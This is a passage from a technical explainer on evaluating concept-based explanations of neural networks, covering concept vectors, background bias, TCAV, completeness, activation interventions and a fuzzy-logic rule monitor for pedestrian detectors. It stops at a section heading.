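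Sharing the weights across positions improved both accuracies for every type of model. A classifier with shared weights has far fewer of them, so it is less likely to pick up an accidental pattern. For example, the "building" classifier with separate weights often responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. The version with shared weights did this much less.

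The difference of means changes least from run to run but had the lowest hard accuracy, so a stable vector is not necessarily aligned with its concept. Its accuracy also hardly improved with more training images, probably because a few horse photographs without grass barely change the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit them.

Training with masks does not guarantee that the score fully matches the concept either. The images with the highest "car" scores showed whole street scenes for the classifier and shiny metal parts for the mask-trained model. Shiny metal is more closely related to cars than roads are, but other objects, such as kettles, have it too.

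The last measurement is augmentation robustness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed each image $x$ in a way that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping it or replacing its background, and recorded the change in activations, $\Delta a_x$. For a vector $v$ of length 1 and $N$ images,

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a_x|}{\|\Delta a_x\|}$$

A robustness value of 1 means the changes do not affect the score. For replaced backgrounds, the classifier with separate weights reached 0.938 and the mask-trained model 0.990. A random vector in a space of 100,000 dimensions would reach about 0.997, because it is almost at right angles to any given change. High robustness is therefore a strength only if the model also detects the concept.

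### Concepts on unusual backgrounds

A model that marks where a concept appears can also depend on the surroundings. In 2025, Schwalbe and colleagues ran experiments on seven networks, mainly to test for this dependence, using 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a part of ImageNet with masks. They sorted scene photographs from Places205 into ten groups, such as roads, fields and snow, then used the masks to cut out each object and paste it onto these backgrounds. They excluded any background for which an image classifier ranked the pasted object among its five most likely classes.

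The table shows the relative change in IoU for six concepts, compared with the average over arbitrary pasted backgrounds. Each value is averaged over the late layers of all seven networks. If a boat model had an average IoU of 0.45, a fall of 37.9% would bring it to 0.28. The "machinery" photographs show engine rooms.

| Concept | Machinery | Road | Field | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
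| Boat | −37.9% | −10.9% | +18.0% | +11.5% |
| Train | −32.5% | −4.9% | +14.8% | +12.2% |
| Car | −27.5% | −6.8% | +10.9% | −6.2% |
| Cow | −17.9% | +0.2% | +8.8% | +14.7% |
| Person | −6.9% | −2.3% | +1.1% | −6.3% |
| Cat | −0.3% | +2.1% | −1.9% | +10.6% |

Not all of this is bias, because engine rooms are full of pipes and edges, and a model with no preference for any background would also mark more wrong pixels there than on a lawn. Boats do better on fields than on water (+14.0%), which is hard to explain if the boat model mainly uses water as a cue. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the fox model treats vegetation as evidence for foxes, since foxes gain 3.5% on fields, where they should be harder to pick out. But grand pianos gain 6.4% on fields, and few training photographs can have shown them there, so plain backgrounds are probably easier for most concepts.

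The differences between concepts are better evidence of bias, because they cannot all be explained by some backgrounds being harder than others in general. Cat models were unaffected by engine rooms and gained 8.4% in indoor scenes, where cats are often found, while cow models lost 19.1% indoors.

Schwalbe and colleagues call the weakness on road scenes alarming and give animals on the road as their main example. On PASCAL VOC, 15 of the 20 concepts did worse on roads than on the average background, but the mean change was only about −2.4%. The clearest losses were for boats, bottles and cars. Horses, cows and sheep changed by about 1% or less, and among the ImageNetS50 concepts, foxes lost 0.9% and wild boars gained 0.7%. The road weakness is widespread but mostly small, and these figures give little support to the worry about animals. The figures are averages over seven networks, so one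 network could still have a serious problem.

Some backgrounds contained the concept despite the filter. The score for "potted plant" fell 16.5% in botanical gardens, presumably in part because the model correctly marked plants that the mask did not include. Without the filter, IoU was generally lower, but the trends were the same.

### Bias in the data or in the network

A concept model can depend on the background because of its training photographs or because of the network. If nearly all the cow photographs show meadows, the model may learn to use grass, and better photographs will fix this. But each activation pixel in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so the network may also represent the same cow differently on a road. New training photographs for the concept model do not change the network's activations.

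To test whether a weakness came from the concept data or the network, Schwalbe and colleagues trained new concept models on objects with random backgrounds. They tried unaltered Places205 photographs, mosaics of pieces from several photographs, and backgrounds from an image generator. A weakness that disappears with the new backgrounds came from the concept data, while one that remains may come from the network.

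All three clearly improved the results on pasted test images and worsened them little or not at all on the original ones. Cow, dog, dining table, motorbike and person were among the concepts that gained most consistently, so biased training data probably did harm their original models. The mosaics were no better than simple photographs, and one random background per training image was enough, so an engineer who has masks can get this improvement with little effort.

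Cluttered backgrounds stay difficult after retraining, which makes a remaining weakness harder to interpret. A more direct test would compare the network's activations well inside the object before and after the background changes. The object's pixels are identical in both images, so any difference in those activations must come from the surroundings.

### What pasting may add

*Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual faults of pasted objects as mismatched lighting, shadows and colour tones at the object's edge, and sometimes the wrong scale or perspective. Networks can be sensitive to these faults even though people may hardly notice them. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that detectors trained on directly pasted objects perform poorly because of artefacts at the edges, and used blending to smooth these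 out.

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that their images need to be realistic only locally, because the concept model scores each position separately. This argument is less convincing for late layers, where an activation pixel near the middle of an object can still depend on the object's edges.

Hard accuracy compares pasted images with untouched ones, so part of the fall from 83% to 55% may be due to pasting artefacts. The background study compares pasted images with each other, so any artefacts they all share cancel out. But an object photographed in daylight will look more out of place in an engine room than on a field, so some of the 38% loss for boats could still come from mismatched lighting.

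During training, the model could learn to use the pasted edge as a cue, since the edge always surrounds the concept. It would then do well on pasted test images for the wrong reason. The small loss on original photographs suggests that this was not a major problem.

A simple control is to paste the object onto a different photograph of its usual surroundings, such as a cow onto another meadow. Any drop in the score compared with the original photograph is then mostly due to pasting, and any further drop when the cow is pasted onto a road is due to the road.

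### A testing procedure

An engineer with an arm model for the pedestrian detector could test it as follows.

1. **List what usually comes with arms**, such as sleeves, torsos and hands. Collect photographs that separate them, for example bare arms, coats on hangers and people with their arms hidden. Measure the results for each group separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
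2. **Train the same model on an untrained copy of the detector**, and on a "blick" category made of randomly chosen classes. If the results are close to those for arms, the arm model may still be a usable detector, but it says little about what the network has learned.
3. **Look at the mistakes.** Examine false positives and images from the whole range of scores, not just the highest. If the model has separate weights for each position, plot the length of the weight vector at each position, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, to see whether it favours one part of the image.
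4. **Compare the arm scores with the labels for other concepts.** *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses this check on language networks and expects results at chance level for unrelated concepts. For "leg", the test set must contain equally many images with both parts, with only arms, with only legs and with neither. Otherwise even a perfect arm model will appear to detect legs.
5. **Change the background.** Paste people onto other photographs of their usual surroundings, then onto roads, snow and cluttered scenes. Also paste objects without arms, to make sure that the model does not respond to pasted edges.
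6. **Retrain if the model fails.** Use masks if they are available, the same weights at every position, and one random background per image. Add the false positives from step 3 to the negative examples, and repeat the tests with new photographs.
7. **Finish with unaltered photographs from the car's own camera**, including rare scenes such as people on motorways at night. If the results there are much worse than on the pasted images, the pasted images were not a good substitute for the road.

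## Whether the network's own decision depends on the concept

Even if the arm model passes all of these tests, the person boxes may still not depend on arms. One of the field's open problems listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

A layer with two filters illustrates the difficulty. The torso filter outputs $z_1 = 1$ if a torso is visible and 0 if not, and the arm filter outputs $z_2$ in the same way for arms. The rest of the network uses $z_1$ as its person score. A concept model that reads $z_2$ detects arms perfectly, but switching $z_2$ from 1 to 0 leaves the person score unchanged. The score is still high in nearly every photograph with an arm, because torsos and arms nearly always appear together. Several common tests of whether a network uses a concept cannot distinguish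 this correlation from dependence.

### Imitating the network with rules

The weakest evidence comes from imitating the network's decisions using concept outputs alone. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) did this with logical rules in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*. They made collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their proper places or mixed up, and trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to tell the two apart. They then attached concept models for eyes, nose and mouth, and turned the resulting masks into statements such as "the nose is above the mouth".

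A program for inductive logic programming (ILP) took the statements for 100 images and searched for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. For VGG16, it found the rule that an image counts as a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The rules gave the same answer as the network on 99.60% of 1,998 test images for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50.

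These high fidelity figures don't show how the networks reach their answers, because all three networks classified more than 99% of the images correctly. Any rule that correctly describes a face must therefore agree with them on more than 99% of the images. If every proper face in the collection also had a tiny blue dot in one corner, and a network used only the dot, the rule about noses and mouths would match that network's answers just as well.

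The images that a network gets wrong would be more informative, because a rule that reflects how the network decides should give the same wrong answers. But each network was more than 99% accurate and made fewer than 20 mistakes on the test images. One could also build images for which two explanations predict different answers, such as a mixed-up face with a blue dot. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may not match the features that matter for the decision, and that they did not check whether the concepts were complete.

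### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness as the share of a network's accuracy that one can recover from concept scores. They train a small network to reconstruct the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, then feed the reconstruction to the original network's remaining layers, which stay frozen. With $A$ for accuracy:

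$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{guessing}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{guessing}}}$$

Guessing among 50 animal species gives 2% accuracy. If a network reaches 90% and the concept scores allow 70%, the completeness is (0.70 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.77.

In the two-filter layer, the arm score alone would have a completeness close to 1. The reconstruction can set $z_1$ equal to $z_2$, which is nearly always correct because torsos and arms appear together. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a related result for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. The part of the completeness score that depends on the concept then measures only the statistical association between the concept and the prediction. A high completeness score therefore does not show that the network uses the concept to make its decision.

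Low completeness is more informative, because it means that the network's accuracy depends on something outside the chosen set of concepts. The network may still depend on the concepts in the set, too. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present. If one concept is missing from the set, the others predict the output no better than guessing, so their completeness is 0, even though the output depends on every one of them.

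Yeh and colleagues divide the credit between concepts by averaging how much each one adds to completeness over all the orders in which they could be added. In the odd-number example with two concepts, all the completeness comes from whichever concept is added second, so each gets half the credit. This is fairer than testing concepts one at a time, but it still measures how much a concept helps predict the label, which it can do through correlation.

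### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Derivatives bring in the network's own computation. Let $a$ be the activations for an image $x$, $v$ the concept vector scaled to length 1, and $h_k$ the function by which the remaining layers compute the score for class $k$. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the concept vector:

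$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

With $X_k$ for the images of class $k$, the TCAV score described earlier is

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means a small step along the vector almost always raises the class score, and a score near 0 means the step almost always lowers it. A score around 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. The calculation leaves out the size of the derivatives, so a concept with a tiny but consistent influence also gets a 1.

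Kim and colleagues found high scores for "striped" in zebras and "red" in fire engines. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include the arm lifting them. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a fairly high score for level 1, which is consistent with the fact that the network tended to grade level 1 cases as level 2.

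In the earlier experiment with captioned pictures, the TCAV scores for the picture and caption concepts closely matched the networks' accuracy without captions for both reported classes, cabs and cucumbers. This is the best evidence for the method, but it covers only four networks and one pair of very distinct concepts.

### The significance test

A random set of images also yields a concept vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in zebras.

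The test is less strict than it appears, because the concept images stay the same in every run. For example, only an averaging step and a linear classifier follow the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, so the gradient there is the same for every photograph and each TCAV score is either 0 or 1. With a difference-of-means vector, the score is 1 exactly when the concept images have a higher average class score than the random images. A high TCAV score in this layer therefore reflects only a correlation between concept and class.

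If the "concept" is itself a random set of the same size, its average class score can fall anywhere among the averages of other random sets, so the share of runs with a TCAV score of 1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 500 runs, a share below about 45% or above about 55% counts as significant, so about 90% of meaningless concepts would pass. A better control is to put many random sets through the whole procedure as if they were concepts and accept the real concept only if its average score is more extreme than nearly all of theirs.

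### When sensitivity misleads

Suppose an engineer trains an arm model on the two-filter layer, using photographs in which torsos and arms always appear together. Both filters then predict the labels equally well. The difference of means is (1, 1), which scaled to length 1 gives weights of about (0.7, 0.7). The person score is $z_1$, so its gradient is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is

$$S = (1, 0) \cdot (0.7, 0.7) = 0.7$$

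The sensitivity is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, even though changing $z_2$ alone has no effect. All of the sensitivity comes from the torso part of the vector.

Choosing the training images more carefully helps. If every photograph shows a torso and only the arms vary, the difference of means becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity drops to 0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends taking all the training images from one class when isolating an unwanted feature. Otherwise the vector may mix that feature with others that do determine the class.

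Even a perfect detector can have the wrong sensitivity. In the earlier brightness example, an arm changed only filter 1, but the SVM's weights were (1, −1). If the class score were simply the output of filter 2, the sensitivity to "arm" would be about −0.7, although adding an arm would not change the score. The difference of means, which pointed along filter 1, correctly gives 0. The choice of images without the concept also matters. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes this choice as rather arbitrary, states that TCAV scores may depend strongly on it, and describes attacks that push the score towards 0 or 1.

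A derivative can also miss a concept that the network does use. Suppose the class score is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present:

$$h = z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$$

The derivative along $z_2$ is $1 - 2z_1$, which is 1 when $z_1 = 0$ and −1 when $z_1 = 1$. If both kinds of image are equally common in the class, the TCAV score is 0.5, which looks like no effect. Yet switching $z_2$ changes the output for every image. Similarly, if the person score has levelled off and extra evidence for arms no longer raises it, the derivative is 0, but removing the arms entirely could still lower the score.

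### Changing the activations

Intervening means making a larger change to the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Adding a multiple of the concept's vector shifts the concept, $a' = a + \alpha v$. Subtracting the activations' component along the vector removes it, $a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$. The remaining layers then compute a new output from $a'$. For the pedestrian detector, the engineer would remove the arm direction at the positions that show arms and check whether the person's box disappears or loses confidence.

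Removing a direction from the activations gives stronger evidence than a derivative, but the result still depends on which vector is removed. In the two-filter layer, removing the direction (0.7, 0.7) from the activations (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the person score falls from 1 to 0, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that the network uses arms. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the score correctly stays at 1. The alignment tests are still needed to establish what a direction represents, because an intervention only shows how the later layers respond to it.

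### Steering an agent in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on a convolutional network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Each of the network's three layers also has 8 × 8 positions, one for each square, with 32 values at each.

Bush and colleagues attached 1 × 1 linear models for two concepts. For each square, one model predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". They labeled the squares by recording what the agent went on to do. The models did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, and larger 3 × 3 models were only slightly better, so the information is mostly at the position matching each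 square.

To test whether the agent's decisions depend on the concept, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length at the same squares.

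| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, concept vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, concept vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because the random vectors succeeded in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons. This may be because almost any disturbance along the short route can keep the agent away from it. Their success also varied greatly between the five random sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore much weaker evidence than the result in layer 3.

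The study provides strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on these directions. After the intervention, the agent's predicted route in the concept models also changed, in line with what the agent then did. But both concepts describe the agent's future actions, so they are much closer to its output than "arm" is to a detector's person box. A detector may respond far less to its concept vectors.

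### Correcting a concept value

Another kind of intervention starts from the value that the concept model should return. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, search for new activations $a'$ that stay close to the original ones but make the concept model $q$ return the corrected values $c'$:

$$\min_{a'} \; \lambda\, L\big(q(a'), c'\big) + d(a, a')$$

Here $L$ penalises wrong concept values, $d$ measures the distance from the original activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For a single linear concept model, the smallest change that reaches a given score is along the concept vector. For example, the arm model with weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and constant −2 gives the activation pixel (0, 1, 1) a score of −2.5 before the sigmoid. The smallest change that raises this score to 1.5 moves the pixel to about (1.71, −0.14, 1.57).

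Laguna and colleagues tried this on networks they trained without concept labels. On photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, correcting the attributes improved the species predictions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the networks use the attributes, because every animal of a species has the same attribute labels. Enough correct attributes practically identify the species, so the edit may simply move the activations towards those typical of that species.

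The same edits did not help on chest x-rays. The network had to decide whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 labels such as fracture and pneumonia, so the correct values should almost determine the answer. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. But the concept models were also much less accurate than those for the animals, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A poor concept vector could make an edit fail even if the network uses the concept.

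### Present in the layer but hardly used

A deepfake detector gives a more direct example of concepts that a layer represents but that barely affect the network's decision. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) analysed a frozen Xception network, a CNN that classifies face images as real or fake. They learned 16 concepts without labels, each with its own decoding and encoding direction, and named them afterwards. A concept that appears around the lower lip had a sensitivity score of 0.97 for "fake". One that mostly covers the background scored 0.03, and one that mostly covers hair also had a negligible effect.

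Vanian and colleagues then transferred the strengths of all 16 concepts from one image to the activations of another. In 87.34% of cases, the network gave the same answer as for the image that supplied the concepts. Some of this agreement would occur by chance because there are only two possible answers. The layer's activations also vary mainly along about 25 directions, so transferring 16 concepts copies much of the first image's representation. The result supports the claim that the decision depends mostly on the concepts taken together, but it doesn't establish the role of any single one.

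They also corrected the network's answer for 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing selected concepts. This is weaker evidence of how the network normally decides, because they chose the changes to make it change its answer.

### Activations that the network never produces

All of these interventions may produce activations unlike any that a real image would. For example, the corrected pixel (1.71, −0.14, 1.57) contains a negative value. Many CNNs set negative values to zero after each convolution, so no photograph could produce the −0.14 in those networks. How the later layers respond to such a value may be unrelated to how they treat arms.

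Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both coordinates come from real activations. They also measured three common intervention methods and found that all three produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

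The difference is harmless if the later layers do not respond to it, but harmful if it triggers a computation that normally stays inactive. Suppose the person score is $z_1 + \max(0, z_2 - 3)$ and $z_2$ never exceeds 1 in photographs. The arm filter then has no influence on the score of any real image, but an intervention that sets $z_2$ to 6 raises the score by 3, so the engineer would find a strong effect that never occurs on the road.

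Laguna and colleagues examined this problem on synthetic data. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals, but at $\lambda = 0.4$ many lay clearly outside the normal range. Most of their experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$. Higher values also made the interventions more effective, so part of the improvement may come from activations that the network would never produce on its own.

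An engineer can reduce the risk by keeping the edited arm score within the range found in real photographs and starting with small shifts. It also helps to measure how far the edited activations lie from the nearest real ones, and to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. Grant and colleagues train the intervention itself with a penalty for unnatural activations, which reduced the problem in a language model without making the intervention less accurate. Finally, the engineer can check the result against real photographs. If removing the arm direction makes boxes disappear, people whose arms are hidden behind a bag should also get lower scores than similar people whose arms are visible.

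### What feeds the concept model and what feeds the output

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, broke the internal computations of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, into small features. For each prompt, they separately identified the features that contributed to a concept model's score and those that contributed to the next token, the word or word fragment that the language model outputs. A language model may, for instance, represent a quoted message as toxic and still continue the sentence harmlessly.

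In Gemma, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed no output tokens. Removing those that contributed only to the output changed the token every time but left the toxicity score at 101.8. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the concept model lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25% of cases. In Llama, the same removal had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

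Other features fed both the toxicity score and the output, and removing them in Gemma changed the next token in 38% of cases. Palit and colleagues looked only at the next token, so the toxicity information could still affect what the model writes later. Their results come from language models and may not carry over to CNNs, but they show that a concept score can drop sharply while the network's immediate output stays the same.

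## Turning concept scores into truth values and checking rules

The arm score can be useful even if the detector doesn't use arms, because the engineer can still treat an arm without a person box as an alarm. The detector's own confidence is a poor substitute because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate box, and so no low score to notice. In 2022 Schwalbe and colleagues built this idea into a general framework that treats concept and detector outputs as truth values and checks them against written rules.

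### From masks and boxes to a rule

Their main rule is "Heads and limbs belong to a person". To evaluate it, the framework needs predicates, which are functions that return a truth value for each pixel position $p$. The value of $\text{eye}(p)$ is the score at $p$ in the eye mask, after enlarging the mask to the size of the image. For $\text{person}(p)$, the framework fills every predicted person box with its confidence score. A pixel inside a box with a score of 0.9 gets 0.9, and a pixel outside all boxes gets 0. The rule is then a function of these values:

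$$F(p) = \big(\text{eye}(p) \lor \text{arm}(p) \lor \text{wrist}(p) \lor \text{leg}(p) \lor \text{ankle}(p)\big) \rightarrow \text{person}(p)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or" and $\rightarrow$ means "implies". A value of $F(p)$ near 1 means that the outputs agree with the rule at this pixel. The alarm value is $M(p) = 1 - F(p)$, and the monitor raises an alarm when $M(p)$ exceeds a threshold. Once the concept models exist, the monitor needs no labels.

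The general form of the rule also accepts a person pixel near $p$, because coarse concept masks often extend slightly beyond the person's box. In early tests, looking for people within a 25 × 25 pixel window improved the results but used a lot of memory. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore compared scores only at the same pixel in the main experiments.

The average of $F$ over a test set gives a consistency score for comparing networks, and the images with the lowest values are good candidates for manual inspection. Schwalbe suggests in the dissertation that, while the car is driving, the system could respond to an alarm by lowering its confidence in the detector or switching to another way of computing the result.

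### Calculating with partial truth

Boolean logic requires a yes or no for every predicate, so it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Fuzzy logic uses the scores directly. Schwalbe and colleagues considered three versions, all of which define "not $a$" as $1-a$ and agree with Boolean logic when every value is 0 or 1. The last column evaluates the rule for a pixel with an eye score of 0.8 and a person score of 0.1, ignoring the other body parts.

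| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ implies $b$ | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $\min(1, 1-a+b)$ | 0.30 |
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | $\max(1-a, b)$ | 0.20 |
| Product | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a+ab$ | 0.28 |

The alarm values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.72. Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5 gives an alarm value of 1, because the eye then counts as present and the person as absent.

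The table uses strong implication, which treats "$a$ implies $b$" as "not $a$, or $b$". Residuated implication, another standard definition, gives 1 whenever $a \le b$. Otherwise it gives $b$ in Gödel logic and $b/a$ in product logic. With this definition, a meaningless difference between two tiny scores in the background would trigger an alarm. For a patch of sky with an eye score of 0.02 and a person score of 0.01, residuated implication gives 0.5 in product logic and 0.01 in Gödel logic, while strong implication in product logic gives 0.98. In the tests, residuated implication produced many false alarms, even after the researchers set all concept scores below 0.005 to 0.

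The result also depends on how the logic defines "or". If all five body parts score 0.15 at some pixel, the combined score is 0.15 in Gödel logic, 0.56 in product logic and 0.75 in Łukasiewicz logic. The last two add up weak evidence, which helps when a blurred limb gets low scores from several models, but they also add up noise.

### Calibration

These calculations assume that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for an eye as for an ankle. Calibration gives scores this shared meaning. In a calibrated eye model, 80% of the pixels that score 0.8 show an eye. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7, seven of which should be correct.

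To measure calibration, one sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_i$ by their score. In each bin, one compares the average score, $\text{conf}(B_i)$, with the share of predictions that are right, $\text{acc}(B_i)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins, while the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_i \big|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

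The ECE can be misleading for small concepts. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 pixels have an eye score of 0.01, and 1% of them show an eye. The other 100 pixels score 0.9, but only 30 of them show an eye. The large bin is perfectly calibrated and the small one is off by 0.6, so the ECE is only 0.006 while the MCE is 0.6. The rule raises alarms at high-scoring pixels, so the MCE is more relevant here. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also suggests the MCE for applications that must avoid risk, because an average can hide large errors.

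The need for calibration led Schwalbe and colleagues to train with plain cross-entropy. Take a group of pixels that look alike to the concept model, and let $q$ be the share of them that show an eye. If the model gives them all the score $p$, the average loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Plain cross-entropy thus rewards calibrated scores. If eye pixels get the weight $\alpha$ and all others $1-\alpha$, the best score becomes

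$$p = \frac{\alpha q}{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)(1-q)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, pixels that show an eye 10% of the time should score 0.92. The Dice loss distorts the scores differently. Over many pixels, it is lowest when the score is 1 wherever $q$ exceeds half the model's Dice coefficient, and 0 everywhere else. If that coefficient is 0.4, a pixel with a 30% chance of showing an eye should score 1.

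The measurements fit this reasoning. For Mask R-CNN, the MCE averaged over the five body parts was 0.15 with plain cross-entropy, 0.62 with Dice and 0.88 with class-weighted cross-entropy. The ECE of the Dice models was only 0.01, which does not reflect their large errors at some scores.

Schwalbe and colleagues then calibrated the trained models further with the Laplace approximation. It replaces each trained weight vector by a bell-shaped distribution of plausible ones, centred on the trained vector. The curvature of the loss determines its width. If the loss barely rises when a weight changes, the training data leave that weight uncertain and the distribution is wide in that direction. For a new activation pixel, the weighted sum before the sigmoid now has an average $s$ and a variance $v$. A common approximation for the resulting score, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid, is

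$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Uncertainty moves scores towards 0.5. For example, an arm model with $s = 1.5$ gives a score of 0.82 if there is no uncertainty and 0.72 if $v = 4$. The method has to store how every pair of weights varies together. For a concept model with 1,000 weights, this is about a million numbers, which is easy to store, but storing them for a whole detector is impractical.

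The correction lowered the MCE from 0.62 to 0.45 for Dice and from 0.88 to 0.77 for class-weighted cross-entropy. The MCE changed little for plain cross-entropy, from 0.146 to 0.140. Choosing the right loss therefore lowered the MCE far more than correcting the scores afterwards.

Calibrated scores also give the three fuzzy logics a probabilistic interpretation. If the probability of an eye is 0.8 and that of a person is 0.1, the probability of an eye without a person is at least 0.7, which is the alarm value in Łukasiewicz logic, and at most 0.8, the value in Gödel logic. If the two are independent, it is 0.72, the value in product logic. The alarm value is better read as a measure of how strongly the outputs contradict each other than as a literal probability, because nearly all human eyes belong to people, so the two scores cannot both be good estimates for this pixel.

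### From pixels to images

A single suspicious pixel may be noise, so Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values within each window of 33 × 33 pixels, which is about as tall as a head in the test images. They used the highest of these averages as the alarm value for the whole image. A missed person who appears small would barely change an average over the whole image.

They defined the errors to be found in the same way. A pixel counts as missed if it lies in a true person box but its person score is at most 0.5. An image counts as faulty if missed pixels fill half or more of at least one 33 × 33 pixel window. 27.7% of the test images were faulty. The share would have been 49.1% with a 17 × 17 window and 95.0% with single pixels.

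Under this definition, missing a lone pedestrian whose box measures 16 × 34 pixels does not make an image faulty, because the box covers less than half a window (545 pixels). But an image does count as faulty if the box of a large, correctly detected person is 17 pixels too narrow on one side. The results therefore describe large missing areas better than they describe missed people, and they leave out the most distant pedestrians.

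### How well the monitor finds errors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,693 COCO validation images with Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. The rule relied on the rather inaccurate body-part masks described earlier.

The main measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen non-error, so random guessing gives 0.5. For single pixels, the AUC was 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. Most non-errors here are background pixels where neither the detector nor the concept models respond, and these are easy to tell from missed limbs.

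Recognising faulty images is harder. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet. Switching from Boolean to fuzzy logic raised it by about 0.01 for Mask R-CNN and 0.02 for EfficientDet. Calibration added less than 0.01 for EfficientDet and almost nothing for Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe and colleagues call both gains slight but consistent, which is fair, though they give no error margins.

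The consistency scores for whole networks are much higher, at 0.991 to 0.994 for Mask R-CNN and 0.975 to 0.988 for EfficientDet, because most pixels contain no body part and the rule holds trivially there. The ranking is therefore more informative than the values. EfficientDet scored lower in every version of the rule, and its person boxes also matched the true ones less well, with a set IoU of 0.68 compared with 0.81 for Mask R-CNN.

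### Comparison with an alarm that never stops

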